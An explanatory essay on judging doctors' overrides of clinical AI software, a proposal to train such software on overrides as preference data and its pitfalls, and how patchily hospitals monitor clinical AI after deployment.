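Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to a man whom the software rated low-risk, and he goes home well three days later. The drugs may have saved him, or he may never have needed them. The value of the override is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but his record shows only what happened. A blind review avoids this problem by judging the doctor's reasoning, but a hospital that wants to know whether overrides help patients still has to estimate what would have happened without them.

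Follow-up can help show whether an override was right, mostly when the doctor withholds treatment. Untreated sepsis usually becomes apparent, so a phone call two days later can reveal a mistake. If the doctor treats, a good result is ambiguous, because the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have needed it. Some patients also can't be reached. Suppose a hospital withholds antibiotics from 100 patients and reaches 80 of them, two of whom developed sepsis. The rate is 2% if none of the other 20 developed it and 22% if all of them did. The true rate is probably near 2%, but some patients may be unreachable because they died or are in another hospital.

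Analysts often try to fill the gap by comparing patients whose doctors overrode the advice with similar patients whose doctors followed it. Statistical matching can balance the two groups on age, test results and anything else in the record. But the record often lacks the additional evidence behind an override. The same problem weakened the TREWS mortality result. This is another reason to write good notes, since an analyst can adjust for a home blood pressure reading if it is recorded.

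Comparing similar clinicians gets around the problem if patients reach them more or less at random, for example through an on-call rota. Suppose Dr. Ames overrides 30% of sepsis alerts and Dr. Boyd 50%, and 6% of Dr. Ames's flagged patients come to serious harm, compared with 5% of Dr. Boyd's. For every 100 flagged patients, Dr. Boyd makes 20 more overrides and has one fewer case of serious harm. The extra overrides can be credited with that difference only if the two doctors are otherwise equally good. Dr. Boyd may also examine patients more often, which could explain the whole difference. Even under ideal conditions, the comparison provides no information about the overrides that both doctors would have made.

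Randomisation gives the most trustworthy answer, but what a hospital learns depends on what it randomises. Randomising who sees an alert, as in the kidney-disease trial, shows whether the alert changes care. To learn about overrides, the hospital would have to randomise patients after their doctor had decided to override, with the doctor either going ahead or following the software. If 1,000 such patients were split equally, and 40 came to harm with the override and 60 without it, overriding would have prevented harm in about 4 patients per 100 (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7).

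A research ethics board could approve this trial only for cases where both choices are reasonable. A doctor with a decisive reason would rightly refuse to take part, so the trial would leave out the best overrides. It would also give only an average, so nobody could tell which of the 500 patients the override had saved.

### Training a model on overrides

Some developers want to feed overrides straight back into the software. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating them as preference data, like the choices between two answers that companies use to train chatbots. If the software recommends a drug and the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, the computer records that she preferred referral in that situation. If she halves the recommended dose, the software also learns which way to adjust the dose.

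The method gives every action a value and assumes that clinicians tend to choose the more valuable one:

probability of preferring the alternative = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the value of the alternative minus the value of the recommendation, and β reflects how reliably the clinician picks the better option. If the two are equally good, the probability that the clinician chooses the alternative is 50%. If the alternative is better by one unit, the probability is 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. The computer adjusts the values to best fit the recorded choices.

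Singh and colleagues let β rise with the clinician's skill to avoid a failure they call suppression bias. Suppose the software correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about a quarter. Of 50 primary care clinicians, 35 refer the patient elsewhere because they lack the skill or confidence to start the drug themselves, and 15 accept the recommendation. If every response counts equally, training steers the model away from this correct advice, and it stops giving it.

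Weighting responses by clinicians' skill can preserve the advice, but only if unskilled responses are discounted enough. In a simple weighted count where an unskilled clinician's response counts 0.3 as much as a skilled one's, overrides total 10.5 and acceptances 15, so the advice is kept. At a weight of 0.5, overrides exceed acceptances by 17.5 to 15. Singh and colleagues use a straight-line formula for convenience and leave comparisons with other formulas to later tests.

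They also sort overrides into five types. The doctor may have had information the software lacked, disagreed on the same information, run out of time, followed a local protocol, or lacked the skill to carry out the advice. Each type calls for a different response. An override caused by lack of time, for example, should not change the recommendation. The classification is useful for an audit, but clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the type from patterns.

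So far there is no evidence that the method works. Singh and colleagues, who list a company called Altitude as their affiliation, say the proposal grew out of a live deployment and that they will report its validation separately. They estimate that 50 clinicians could generate 500,000 or more records in six months, but they call this figure illustrative.

The method's greatest weakness is that it rates a clinician as skilled in a field if the current model predicts her choices well. An internist who keeps rejecting a drug because her patients tell her about side effects that nobody records will look unpredictable, so her overrides will count for less. A clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation could look highly skilled once the model favours its own advice. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose testing the finished model against patients' outcomes and rejecting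 it if its preferred actions are associated with worse results. However, missing outcomes are a problem for that test too, and they acknowledge that it would need careful causal methods.

Skilled clinicians can also share a mistake. If they all trained in the same region and learned to refer too few patients, the weighting gives that habit more influence. Once the model stops recommending referral, clinicians have no recommendation to override, and a low override rate will make the system appear to work well. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model rates poorly and tracking the advice it no longer gives.

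In their method, the value of an action depends partly on the clinic's payment contract, so the software could rate the same treatment differently for the same patient if the contract changed. This would mislead a doctor who reads the recommendation as purely medical.

It would be safer to train only on overrides that reviewers have judged appropriate, with the additional evidence written down. That would yield hundreds of examples instead of hundreds of thousands, but far fewer of them would train the model to repeat someone's bad habit.

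### Whether hospitals keep watching

All of this depends on hospitals continuing to monitor the software after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software once it was in use.

Yesil's conclusion that human oversight disappears as soon as the software goes live is too strong. Researchers often stop writing about a project once it launches, so a study may omit oversight that the hospital has. Even if the 12 studies covered a random sample of deployments, the true share with formal oversight could be as high as about a quarter. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal oversight.

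Other sources suggest that monitoring is patchy. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI tools, 92% said they had evaluated them, but "validation" meant anything from checking a workflow to tracking accuracy and bias over time.

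There are exceptions. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI applications in use, and an independent team tests the riskier ones before deployment and monitors them afterwards, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features, adds at least 12 a month, and used to track them in spreadsheets.

Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline offered little help with measures or statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* adds that researchers still need to establish which results should trigger action, and how to measure over-reliance and loss of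 skill alongside accuracy.

Most of this monitoring concerns the software, but a model can stay accurate for years while doctors stop reading its output. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital could check these by asking doctors what the tool was never tested on, timing their responses to alerts, counting how often managers reverse overrides, and trying to cancel a recommended order during a night shift. If doctors typically dismiss a sepsis alert within two seconds, the hospital should find out why, even if the model is accurate.
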